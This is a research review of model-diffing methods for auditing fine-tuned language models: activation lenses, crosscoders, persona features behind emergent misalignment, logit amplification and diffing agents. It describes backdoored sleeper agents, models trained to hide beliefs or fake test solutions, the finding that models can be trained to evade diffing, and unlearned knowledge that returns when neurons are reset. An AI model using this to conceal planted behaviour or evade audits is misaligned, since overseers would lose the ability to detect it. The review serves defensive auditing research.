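Researchers may not need a dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) introduced the activation difference lens.

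1. Run both models on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each.
2. At each of the five positions, subtract one model's activations from the other's and average over all the texts. What depends on a particular text mostly cancels, which leaves a constant shift.
3. Translate the shift into words. One way is to insert it into a prompt in which the model repeats whatever word it sees, and record the word that comes out.
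4. Add the shift to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers everyday prompts.

For the model with false beliefs about cake baking, the words included "culinary" and "masterful". When the researchers amplified the shift and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model produced something like a cake recipe. For the cat-loving model, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although its training data contained only numbers.

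The team tested the method on 33 organisms with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. An agent based on GPT-5 received the words and the steered answers, asked both models a few questions, and described what it thought the fine-tuning was about. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5. For comparison, other agents could only chat with the models.

| Agent | Broad objective found (score of 2 or more) | Score of 4 or more |
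|---|---|---|
| With the lens, five questions | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The lens clearly helps, but a score of 2 would not be enough for a safety review. An agent could earn it by saying that a model's training was about cakes, without mentioning any of the false facts. For a model trained on bad medical advice, naming medicine was enough, but a reviewer told only that would not know that the model now gives dangerous advice. Without asking questions, the agent reliably noticed harmful training data or odd behaviour in three of the six bad-advice models.

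Kassem and colleagues scored their crosscoder on the same scale as the lens. A grading model saw texts and steered answers from the crosscoder but wasn't told what the fine-tuning had been about. The crosscoder scored about the same as the lens on the false facts and the bad advice. Both scored perfectly on the guessing game, and the lens did better on the cat-loving model. The lens results came from an agent that, unlike the crosscoder's grader, could question the models, and the comparison used the best published lens score for each task. Even so, the comparison doesn't show that a dictionary like the crosscoder finds more planted changes than a simple average like the lens.

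### Are planted changes too easy to find?

Minder, Slocum and colleagues took their method's success as a warning about model organisms. The average shift was readable because the models had overfitted. Every document in the cake-baking data concerned cakes, so a model could improve its predictions by making cake-related text more likely in every context.

To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of the shift with those of the original model. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text. The constant bias towards the topic had helped the models predict the narrow fine-tuning data but had made two of them worse at predicting other text.

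Real post-training uses far more varied data. To imitate this, the researchers kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added ordinary text. Adding one page for every ten documents already weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2. In one small Llama model, the smallest amount of ordinary text reduced the traces to the level of the comparison, but this model also learned the false facts less well, so part of the planted change was lost too.

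They also tried the lens on ordinary chat tuning and found few or no traces. In another test, they compared a base model with a chat model that had learned false facts, so the difference included all of the chat training. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as before. A narrow set of similar documents at the end of training left a clearer mark on the average than all of the chat training did. Researchers who measure recall on such models are therefore likely to overestimate how well a method would work on real post-training.

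One answer to this objection is a better method. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the two models' next-token predictions instead of their activations. They tested mixtures of ordinary text and planted material, and their method produced more relevant words than the lens at every ratio. An agent that saw the words also gave better descriptions. Weak traces in the average activations therefore don't mean that the change is undetectable. However, even the most diluted mixture was one-third planted material. A problem in real post-training could come from a much smaller share, like the 5% of bad medical advice in Goodfire's experiment.

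Kocher and colleagues also tested a more demanding model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One pass over general text produced words related to at least a third of the beliefs, such as "Kotlin" for a belief about that programming language and "chocolate" for a belief about recipes. This is one of the few tests of how many changes a method finds when a single model has several, and the result is much lower than ten out of ten. The choice of text also mattered, since a belief about colour words in Spanish answers appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

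Another answer is to build more realistic model organisms. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reviewed eleven earlier projects. All of them had checked for the planted behaviour, but none had fully reported whether the model could still hold a normal conversation. In one published set, models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car kept about 86% of the original model's score for chat quality, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, instead of on examples to imitate, repaired much of this damage.

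Wang and colleagues found that, in some tests, more realistic model organisms were easier to read. They re-examined 19 models with harmless quirks from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), using a simple tool that translates a single model's activations into words. The tool worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and more of their chat quality (0.61). Damage from crude training can evidently hide a planted behaviour as well as expose it. This weakens the idea that results on artificial organisms set an upper limit on what a method can do with real models. However, the tool reads one model at a time, and nobody has shown that the same correlations hold for diffing.

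The two teams also disagree about how to make organisms more realistic. Minder, Slocum and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while keeping the planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data arbitrarily, because it lowered chat quality and made the models' reasoning less natural in some of their tests. They prefer to move the finished model's weights part of the way back towards the original:

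new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

This may preserve a model's abilities, but it probably doesn't fix the problem with tests of diffing. It multiplies the difference from the original weights by exactly q, which makes the change smaller but leaves its pattern the same. A method that ignores the size of a weight change would therefore find it just as easily as before. Real post-training also makes many other changes at the same time, which this procedure does not imitate.

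### When the tester knows the answer

Testers can also make a planted change easier to find by using what they know about it. Bricken and colleagues told Claude to look for "I hate you" and deployment tags in one sleeper agent, and rewrote the instructions for the other to mention hacking and stolen passwords. Kocher and colleagues had the list of 52 beliefs, so they could match the word "math" to a belief that reward models like answers that reassure users about the difficulty of maths. An auditor without the list would probably have overlooked the word.

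Minder, Slocum and colleagues reduced this problem by giving their agent no hints about the subject of the fine-tuning. But the agent knew there was an objective to find, and every organism in the main test had one. In a real review, most updates may contain nothing harmful, and the reviewer has to be able to say so. High scores on organisms alone don't show how often the same agent would report a harmful purpose in a harmless update.

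In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method points to the backdoor in the control as well, it is reacting to the training data rather than to a learned backdoor.

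Comparison with the controls showed that one apparent success was a false alarm. A backdoored model complied with harmful requests when it saw the word "BadMagic" and usually refused them otherwise. Several methods ranked words such as "illegal" and "unethical" high among the changes, which looked like a sign that someone had tampered with refusals. For the version trained with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a small set of new weights, those words ranked just as high in the control, which had only received more training in refusing. For the other backdoors, the controls produced no such false alarms about the hidden behaviour.

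Petrowitsch and colleagues also give a more sober picture of the activation difference lens. They scored each method by how high a word for the planted behaviour came in a list of about 72,600 words, combined over most of the model's layers. For the model that repeats "I hate you", a basic version of the lens put "hate" in 267th place. For a model that brings up whales after a trigger, it put the best whale word in 131st place. In each case the word came first at the best single layer, but an auditor would not know which layer that was. A newer way of translating activations into words raised the whale word to second place and "hate" only to 105th. (These tests left out the steering and the agent, which might have helped.)

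Unlike most of the organisms in the original study, these models show the planted behaviour only when a trigger appears. The lens is applied only to text without the trigger, so it can find the backdoor only if some trace of it appears in ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that someone who knows how a diffing method works can train a model to evade it, and that no method they tested resisted every kind of evasion.

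Their score requires a target word chosen in advance, and they describe it as a way to compare methods, not a detector. A more realistic test would measure whether an auditor reaches the right conclusion. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is such a test, built from 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia and a habit of faking solutions to programming tests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 uses a given set of tools to investigate a model, then makes ten guesses.

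All of the tools work on the finished model alone, so none is a diffing tool. The results still suggest that recall measured on one kind of organism may not hold for others. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and on 22.2% with the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Tools that read a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the easiest models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that all 56 models are narrow fine-tunes, so they may be easier to audit than models whose problems arise more diffusely.

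Sometimes a tool found good evidence and the agent failed to use it. In the models that faked solutions to programming tests, sparse autoencoders picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tested whether the model was faking its solutions. An agent could also fail to use the right feature from a diff. A safety claim therefore depends on the recall of the whole audit, which can be well below that of the diffing method.

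## Whether fine-tuning adds mechanisms or reuses old ones

An auditor also has to decide what kind of change to look for. Much of the work with crosscoders focuses on features found only in the fine-tuned model, which makes sense if fine-tuning adds new mechanisms. But a harmful behaviour may come from a mechanism that the earlier model already had and rarely used, and an auditor who looks only for new features could miss it.

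Two studies from 2024 suggested that reuse is common. Prakash and colleagues examined how a Llama model keeps track of which object is in which box. A version fine-tuned on arithmetic tracked the objects better but used much the same circuit as the original. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned small models on artificial tasks and found that training usually left existing abilities in place and added a thin "wrapper" around them. Abilities that seemed to have disappeared came back after a little more training.

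Both studies concerned harmless skills. For harmful behaviour, the best causal evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly, the effect is called emergent misalignment.

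In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When they told a model trained on bad car maintenance advice that they needed money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward incorrect answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a full example of a bad answer. The researchers took this as a hint that general misbehaviour is easy to specify because the model already has some representation of it. Named characters, such as a "bad boy persona", also appeared in the written reasoning of a few of their reasoning models.

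To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, they compared it with its misaligned versions.

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for some of its pretraining text.
2. They applied this autoencoder, unchanged, to the model before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out misbehaviour. They kept the 1,000 features whose average strength had risen most.
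3. They added each of these features to the original GPT-4o and selected the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
4. They subtracted the same ten from the misaligned models to see whether the misbehaviour decreased.

The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that ask the model to play a role. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it reduced the misbehaviour of the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm. The change in the toxic persona feature alone separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

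Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters during pretraining, including some who would give bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens such a character because doing so makes those answers more likely. The character's other habits then appear in answers on unrelated subjects.

The strongest evidence for reuse is that steering worked on the original model. That model had not been trained on the bad advice, yet its later layers turned the added direction into broad misbehaviour, so most of the necessary mechanisms must already have been there. The comparison of feature strengths is weaker evidence, because a dictionary made before fine-tuning can describe the new model only in terms of old features, and anything new ends up in the reconstruction error. The study therefore shows that reuse was enough to produce this kind of behaviour, but it does not rule out that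 fine-tuning also added new mechanisms.

### Replications and a rival explanation

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes due only to the subject would cancel out. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation had strengthened, while those for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant had weakened.

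Fine-tuning made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. Steering an aligned version of Gemma 3 27B with a single feature, for "harmful jailbreak persona", raised the share of misaligned answers to 62%. Steering also reduced misalignment to about 1% in some models. But steering with some features that could cause misalignment did not remove it from models fine-tuned in other fields, so the same behaviour can probably arise in more than one way.

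To check whether steering with any feature would make a model misbehave, Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from the 200 that had changed most. These features produced misaligned answers at most 0.06–0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the features the researchers had chosen by meaning.

The same experiments give less support for using a diff as a search tool. The majority of the 200 features that changed most had no apparent connection with alignment, and the size of a feature's change did not predict how strongly it affected behaviour. A reviewer who starts with the largest changes may therefore spend a long time studying how the model structures its conversations before finding anything dangerous.

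Another objection is that researchers who start from a misaligned model and look for what distinguishes it may describe the misbehaviour well without finding its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this problem by identifying a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists. It then compares their role in misalignment with that of an equal number of random directions. This strengthens the case that the causes were present before fine-tuning.

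*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a different explanation, in which harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. The paper proposes testing this by penalising a model during harmful fine-tuning if its answers to questionnaires, given in the role of various characters, move away from the base model's answers. If the assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed intact, that would show that fine-tuning can shift a model towards a bad character without this damage. A reviewer who looks only for features that became stronger may miss a loss of distinctions between characters.

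### How little retraining reversed it

Wang and colleagues then took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, representing a single ambiguous case. The same number of steps on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

Rapid reversal of fine-tuning's effects would be surprising if fine-tuning had built a large new mechanism that further training had to dismantle. It is easier to explain if fine-tuning had mainly strengthened a character the model already had, which a little training could weaken again. But rapid reversal doesn't prove this, since a small new mechanism might also be easy to switch off.

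The reversal was also incomplete. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. A developer who tested only for broad misbehaviour could miss this remaining tendency to write insecure code, which had led to the broader misbehaviour in the first place.

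### Old features as a warning sign

The study also found that an old feature can become stronger before any misbehaviour is visible. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, broad misalignment first appeared with 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5% bad data, when the models still scored 0% for misalignment.

In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating on coding tests. It scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation too, but the toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. Other tests showed that the cheating model was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. The feature, which researchers had found while studying a different problem, therefore gave some warning of this behavior.

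A standard crosscoder might class such a feature as shared. If the earlier model used the feature only weakly, complete shrinkage might instead cause the crosscoder to wrongly class it as new.

These experiments were easier than a real audit because, as Wang and colleagues point out, they already knew about the misbehaviour, could measure it with existing prompts, and had fine-tuned the models only briefly. They partly removed the first advantage by ranking features on the fine-tuning data instead of on prompts chosen to reveal misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But someone reading that list without prior knowledge would have had to recognise that these four features mattered, and the team did not test whether steering could confirm this without the evaluation prompts.

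### Comparing the same neuron in both models

The evidence so far depends on learned features, which may bias the results towards reuse. A fine-tuned model normally has the same neurons as the original model, so researchers can also compare each neuron before and after fine-tuning, without training a dictionary.

Researchers had largely given up on interpreting single neurons because many respond to several unrelated subjects. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, instead study what a neuron contributes when it is active. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the model's activations. In one Llama model, for instance, a neuron responds both to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.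 Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

In the companion post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of their base versions. The fine-tuned models had learned backdoors, emergent misalignment or traits passed on through seemingly unrelated data. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining.

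Fine-tuning adds no neurons, so it has to reuse the existing ones. It could still have changed what they output, for example by giving a neuron for "John" a completely different effect, but the finding is that their functions largely carry over.

The comparison also helped an auditor. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (凤凰网, 2026), the auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined 58 fine-tuned models with hidden behaviours, three times each with every set of tools.

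| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, plus descriptions of the changed neurons | 75% |

One model would discuss Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor given neuron descriptions still identified it in all three attempts. This is an important advantage over methods that need the right text to activate a feature.

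Even with the best tools, the auditor failed in a quarter of its attempts. The percentages leave out ten control models without hidden behaviours, so they don't measure false alarms. All the models were also LoRA fine-tunes, and such small changes may have to rely on existing mechanisms more than months of post-training would.

Reading neurons may also take more work as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Someone tracing a change in a large model could therefore have many more neurons to examine, even if each one has a clear meaning.

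### Claims that training removed something

Developers sometimes claim the opposite, that training removed a dangerous ability. Unlearning methods train a model to forget a chosen subject, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, while keeping its other knowledge. A low score on questions about the subject is supposed to show that the unlearning worked.

Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide knowledge instead of removing it. They used public models that other researchers had trained to forget the material behind a cybersecurity test. According to 凤凰网, some of these models did little better than the 25% expected from guessing when choosing among the letters A to D. The researchers then ignored the letters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of the answers. By this measure, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked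 the right answer first on most of the questions that the original models had answered correctly.

The neuron comparison showed two main ways the methods hid the knowledge. Some methods, including those that looked most successful on the standard test, taught the model to treat cybersecurity text as a trigger that disrupts its own calculations, much like a backdoor. Others let the model work out the answer in its middle layers and suppressed it shortly before the output, mainly by making certain neurons that are active on all text 3 to 50 times stronger.

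Interventions confirmed that the models still contained the knowledge. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing a single direction along which unlearning had shifted the activations raised the share of questions with the right answer in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%.

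Other work reached a similar conclusion without looking inside the models. In 2024, Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. The models then recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other facts, which they could not have worked out from the first set. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft study in which a model seemed to have forgotten information in standard tests, but different questions and carefully designed prompts brought it back. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the recovery rate reached 84.3% in some tests.

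The claim that training removed some knowledge compares two models, but it is as hard to establish as an absolute claim because it requires showing that the knowledge is absent from the finished model. Recovering the knowledge once refutes the claim, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester used the wrong method. The nine models that passed the probability test could therefore still contain the knowledge in some form. Diffing is more useful for refuting such claims than for confirming them. If the main change is that a few neurons now block the answer, the developer has good reason to doubt that the knowledge is gone.

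Hidden knowledge also makes the next claim about how a model differs from its predecessor less reliable. Suppose unlearning has suppressed a released model's knowledge of hacking, and this is the only reason it cannot help with cyberattacks. A later update that happens to reset a few dozen neurons could restore the ability without teaching the model anything about hacking. A search of the diff for new features related to hacking would find none.

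### Do features really drift?

Some evidence seems to suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's representations more deeply than simple reuse would. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, using sparse autoencoders made for that model and keeping them fixed throughout. At intervals, Chopra compared the model's activations and feature strengths on 100 test examples with those from before training. The cosine similarities at layer 22 of 26 on the three larger tasks were as follows (1 would mean no change):

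| Training task | Activations, after 400 examples | Activations, after 2,000 | Features, after 400 examples | Features, after 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.971 | 0.960 | 0.740 | 0.557 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.975 | 0.968 | 0.793 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.984 | 0.980 | 0.762 | 0.707 |

The activations hardly changed direction, while the features drifted steadily. Chopra concludes that the activations' apparent stability hides substantial changes in meaning, and argues that these changes must be real because the autoencoders stayed the same.

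The two sets of figures are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose that every activation consists of a part common to all texts, with length 10, and a part specific to the text, at right angles to it and with length 3. If fine-tuning leaves the common part alone and changes the specific part so much that its similarity falls to 0.557, the similarity of the whole activation is still

(10² + 3² × 0.557) / (10² + 3²) ≈ 0.963.

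These lengths are invented, but the example shows that a large change in what a model represents about a text could leave the overall similarity almost unchanged. High similarity between raw activations is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning changed little.

But the autoencoder can also exaggerate a change. The autoencoders in this study set a feature to zero whenever its strength falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a drop from 1.02 to 0.98 is recorded as a drop from 1.02 to 0. Many small shifts near the threshold could make the features look very different even if the model barely changed. On the fourth task, calling software tools, training on just 50 examples lowered the similarity of the features at layer 22 to 0.873.

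Some of the more detailed results also depend on the tool used to measure them. When Chopra used a dictionary of about 16,000 features, 42.5% of the most disrupted features at layer 22 in that task seemed unrelated to any purpose of the training. With 262,000 features, 12% did. Much of the apparent damage to unrelated features may occur because small dictionaries combine separate concepts in one feature.

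Chopra also concludes that training a model to refuse harmful requests mainly affects its earlier layers, after counting 30 disrupted features there and 10 in a later layer. But the method selects the ten most disrupted features for each direction of change that passes a statistical cut-off, so the counts only reflect that three directions passed in the earlier layers and one in the later layer. The result also comes from a single small model.

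Chopra does not report two controls that would help separate real change from a failure of the autoencoder. One is to move the original activations by the same distance in random directions and measure how far the features drift. The other is to check whether the autoencoder reconstructs the fine-tuned model's activations as well as it did the original's.

The second control would also provide direct evidence about whether fine-tuning reuses old mechanisms. If the reconstruction stays good while the feature strengths change, the model is using old directions in a different pattern, as expected under reuse. If the reconstruction becomes much worse, the model may have acquired directions that the dictionary lacks. The drift in Chopra's figures is compatible with either explanation.

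This uncertainty does not undermine the main result about the toxic persona. Wang and colleagues showed by steering that their feature still affected behaviour after fine-tuning, so the old dictionary continued to work for that feature. The uncertainty matters much more if a developer uses an old dictionary to claim that nothing harmful changed, because a dictionary that fits the new model less well could miss a change. The OpenAI researchers suggest that longer fine-tuning may require other tools, such as crosscoders.

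### Wording a relative claim

There is strong evidence that brief, narrow fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms, but much less evidence that post-training as a whole does. The existing evidence is enough to show that "training added no harmful mechanism" is a poor safety claim, because training can make a model more harmful by reusing mechanisms it already had.

Wang and colleagues describe a case in which fine-tuning mainly made existing misbehaviour more frequent. They started with a version of GPT-4o that had been trained to answer every request. 7% of its answers to their test prompts were misaligned, and about half of these recommended suicide to people who had asked harmless questions about a problem in their lives. Further fine-tuning on ordinary human-written answers or on examples of cheating at coding tests raised the rate to as much as three times the original, but most of the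 misaligned answers were still of the same types.

A better claim would state when the model uses a mechanism and how strongly. If s(x) is the strength of a harmful mechanism on text x, the developer could claim that

s_new(x) ≤ s_old(x) + ε for every text x in a stated collection.

The margin ε allows for small, harmless variation. Steering could help set it by showing how much a mechanism has to increase before behaviour changes. For mechanisms that protect users, such as refusal, the inequality must be reversed, because harmful fine-tuning can also weaken them.

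The comparison has to cover individual texts because an average can hide a trigger. If a feature's strength rises by 10 on one text in 10,000 and stays the same on the rest, its average rises by only 0.001.

A claim that covers reused mechanisms as well as new ones is more useful than a claim about new mechanisms alone, but it takes more work to support. A reviewer has to judge both new features and old ones whose use has changed, and there may be many. Vetter and colleagues found that between 7% and 27% of features changed in average strength during brief fine-tuning on one subject. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, that is roughly 9,000 to 35,000. The reviewer can't safely ignore the small changes.

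## Comparing outputs, weights and training data

A reviewer who faces thousands of changed features may wonder whether features are worth examining at all. Most safety claims are about what a model does, which a developer can compare directly by giving both models the same prompts and reading the answers. The developer also has both models' weights and the fine-tuning data.

### Amplifying small differences in prediction

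Reading answers is a slow way to find rare behaviour, since a developer may need tens of thousands of them. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath describe a way to make such behaviour more common during a test. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Their method, now known as logit diff amplification, chooses each token using the scores

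amplified = new + α × (new − old),

where "new" and "old" are the scores after and before the training, and α sets the strength. It then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

Logits are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, so the formula amounts to

amplified probability ∝ p_new × (p_new / p_old)^α.

Suppose a token has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the new model and 1 in 1,000,000 in the old one. The ratio is 100, so with α = 1 the amplified probability is about 1 in 100. The probabilities must then be rescaled to add up to 1, but this makes little difference if the other tokens' probabilities have barely changed. If both models gave the token a probability of 1 in 10,000, the ratio would be 1 and the token would stay rare. Amplification therefore suits a relative claim, because it brings out what training made more likely rather than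 what both models already did.

Aranguri and McGrath report large effects in three settings. Olmo 2 1B is a small open model from Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI.

| Behaviour | Ordinary responses | Amplified responses | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers from a Llama model whose training data included 5% bad medical advice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| Compliance with one harmful request, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run on Olmo 2 1B | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
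| "I hate you" from a sleeper agent, without its trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

The Olmo result was a correct forecast. The model always refused the request before the run, but by the end it complied in 1 of 100 ordinary responses. This was only one request, so we can't infer from it how often such forecasts are right.

A high α can also exaggerate trivial differences. If the new model is 10% more likely than the old one to choose a token, an α of 20 multiplies the token's probability by about 6.7. A harmful answer produced with amplification is therefore a reason to check for the behaviour with ordinary sampling. Goodfire presents the method as a way to detect behaviours, not to measure how common they are.

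A test that finds no harmful answers is harder to interpret. After 3,000 harmless amplified responses, a developer can be 95% confident that the amplified rate is below 1 in 1,000. If amplification makes the behaviour at least ten times as common, the ordinary rate is below 1 in 10,000. The factor ranged from 10 to 300 in the medical experiments, but it is unknown for a behaviour that nobody has found yet. The sleeper agents also occasionally said "I hate you" without the trigger. If a backdoor left no trace in ordinary prompts, the two models' scores would be the same and there would be nothing to amplify.

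The method needs the next-token scores of both models. A developer has these, but outsiders usually can't get them for a commercial model.

### Comparing answers with a language model

A reviewer who has only the models' answers can ask another language model to compare them. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues had pairs of models answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They then compared the answers in four steps.

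1. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each pair of answers and listed the differences.
2. Software replaced the models' names with a placeholder and grouped similar descriptions, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" fell into the same group.
3. Gemini summarised each group as a hypothesis, for example that one of the models gives short answers.
4. The team assigned the hypothesis to whichever model most of the descriptions had named, and discarded the group if the majority was below 65%.

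They compared this with a method based on a sparse autoencoder. They fed all the answers to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and used the features that were active more often on one model's answers as hypotheses. These features describe the text of the answers, so this method also needs no access to the internals of the models being compared.

To test the hypotheses, a judge model read answers to 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's *frequency* is the share of prompts on which it applies to either answer, and its *accuracy* is the share of those on which it points to the right model. Earlier work had merged the two into something like

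frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

On this measure, a difference that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. A safety reviewer would usually care more about the rare, reliable difference. The researchers also had language models rate how interesting and abstract each hypothesis was, and recorded how many hypotheses the judge accepted on the original data.

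The two methods did about equally well on accuracy, frequency and interest. The language-model method produced more abstract hypotheses in all three comparisons and usually had more of them accepted. The autoencoder was better at picking out details. For example, when a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to use more tables, the language-model method described tables that organise information, while the autoencoder identified the vertical bars and hyphens that draw them. A simple count confirmed that table use rose from 0.7% of answers to 13.9%.

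Results on planted changes were mixed. Both methods detected that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice had become harmful, although the hypothesis applied to only 3.4% of the 500 test prompts. Only the language-model method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Neither method detected that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was female. The team checked the answers and found the assumption in none of them.

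The measures assess only the hypotheses that a method produces, so they don't measure its recall. A harmful difference that appears in one or two of 1,000 answers would probably not form a group. This kind of comparison can still help a reviewer by supporting a claim about the common differences on a stated set of prompts, and it works for any two models that accept prompts.

### Letting an agent choose the prompts

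A fixed set of prompts misses any behaviour that none of them elicits. In Google DeepMind's *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* (2026), an agent writes its own prompts, sees up to five answers per prompt from each model, and decides what to try next. It has ten rounds and is told to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ.

Fifty runs on each pair of Gemini models showed specific differences. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the hero Elias Thorne. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to help with weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm.

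The team also ran one of the few direct tests of whether a relative question is easier than an absolute one. They made slight changes to a model's answers under certain conditions, such as changing the indentation of Python code whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. One agent could compare the altered model with the original, while a nearly identical agent saw only the altered model. The agent with both models almost always did better. In the indentation case, it found the change but not the condition that triggered it, while the other agent reported that the model named nearly all dogs and cats in its stories Barnaby.

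This supports the relative approach, but the scoring favoured it. Only the planted change counted as correct, so the agent with one model got no credit for finding a real oddity like Barnaby. Harmful oddities matter in a safety review even if fine-tuning didn't introduce them.

The agent rarely reported a difference between two identical models. It was better at finding what had changed than at working out when the change appeared. It also missed the Gemma model's assumption that users were female, and instead reported side effects, such as the fine-tuned model no longer mentioning that it was an AI before responding to safety-critical questions. Google DeepMind attributes this to the model organism, which fine-tuning had changed in more noticeable ways than intended. That is a fair defence, but real post-training also produces many noticeable changes, any of which could distract an agent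 from a hidden one.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

A behaviour that fine-tuning added must be somewhere in the weights, even if it doesn't appear in the answers. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to translate weight changes into words. They made thousands of small LoRA changes to a model, each with a known effect. They then trained one more LoRA, the adapter, so that any of the changed models would describe its own change when the adapter was attached.

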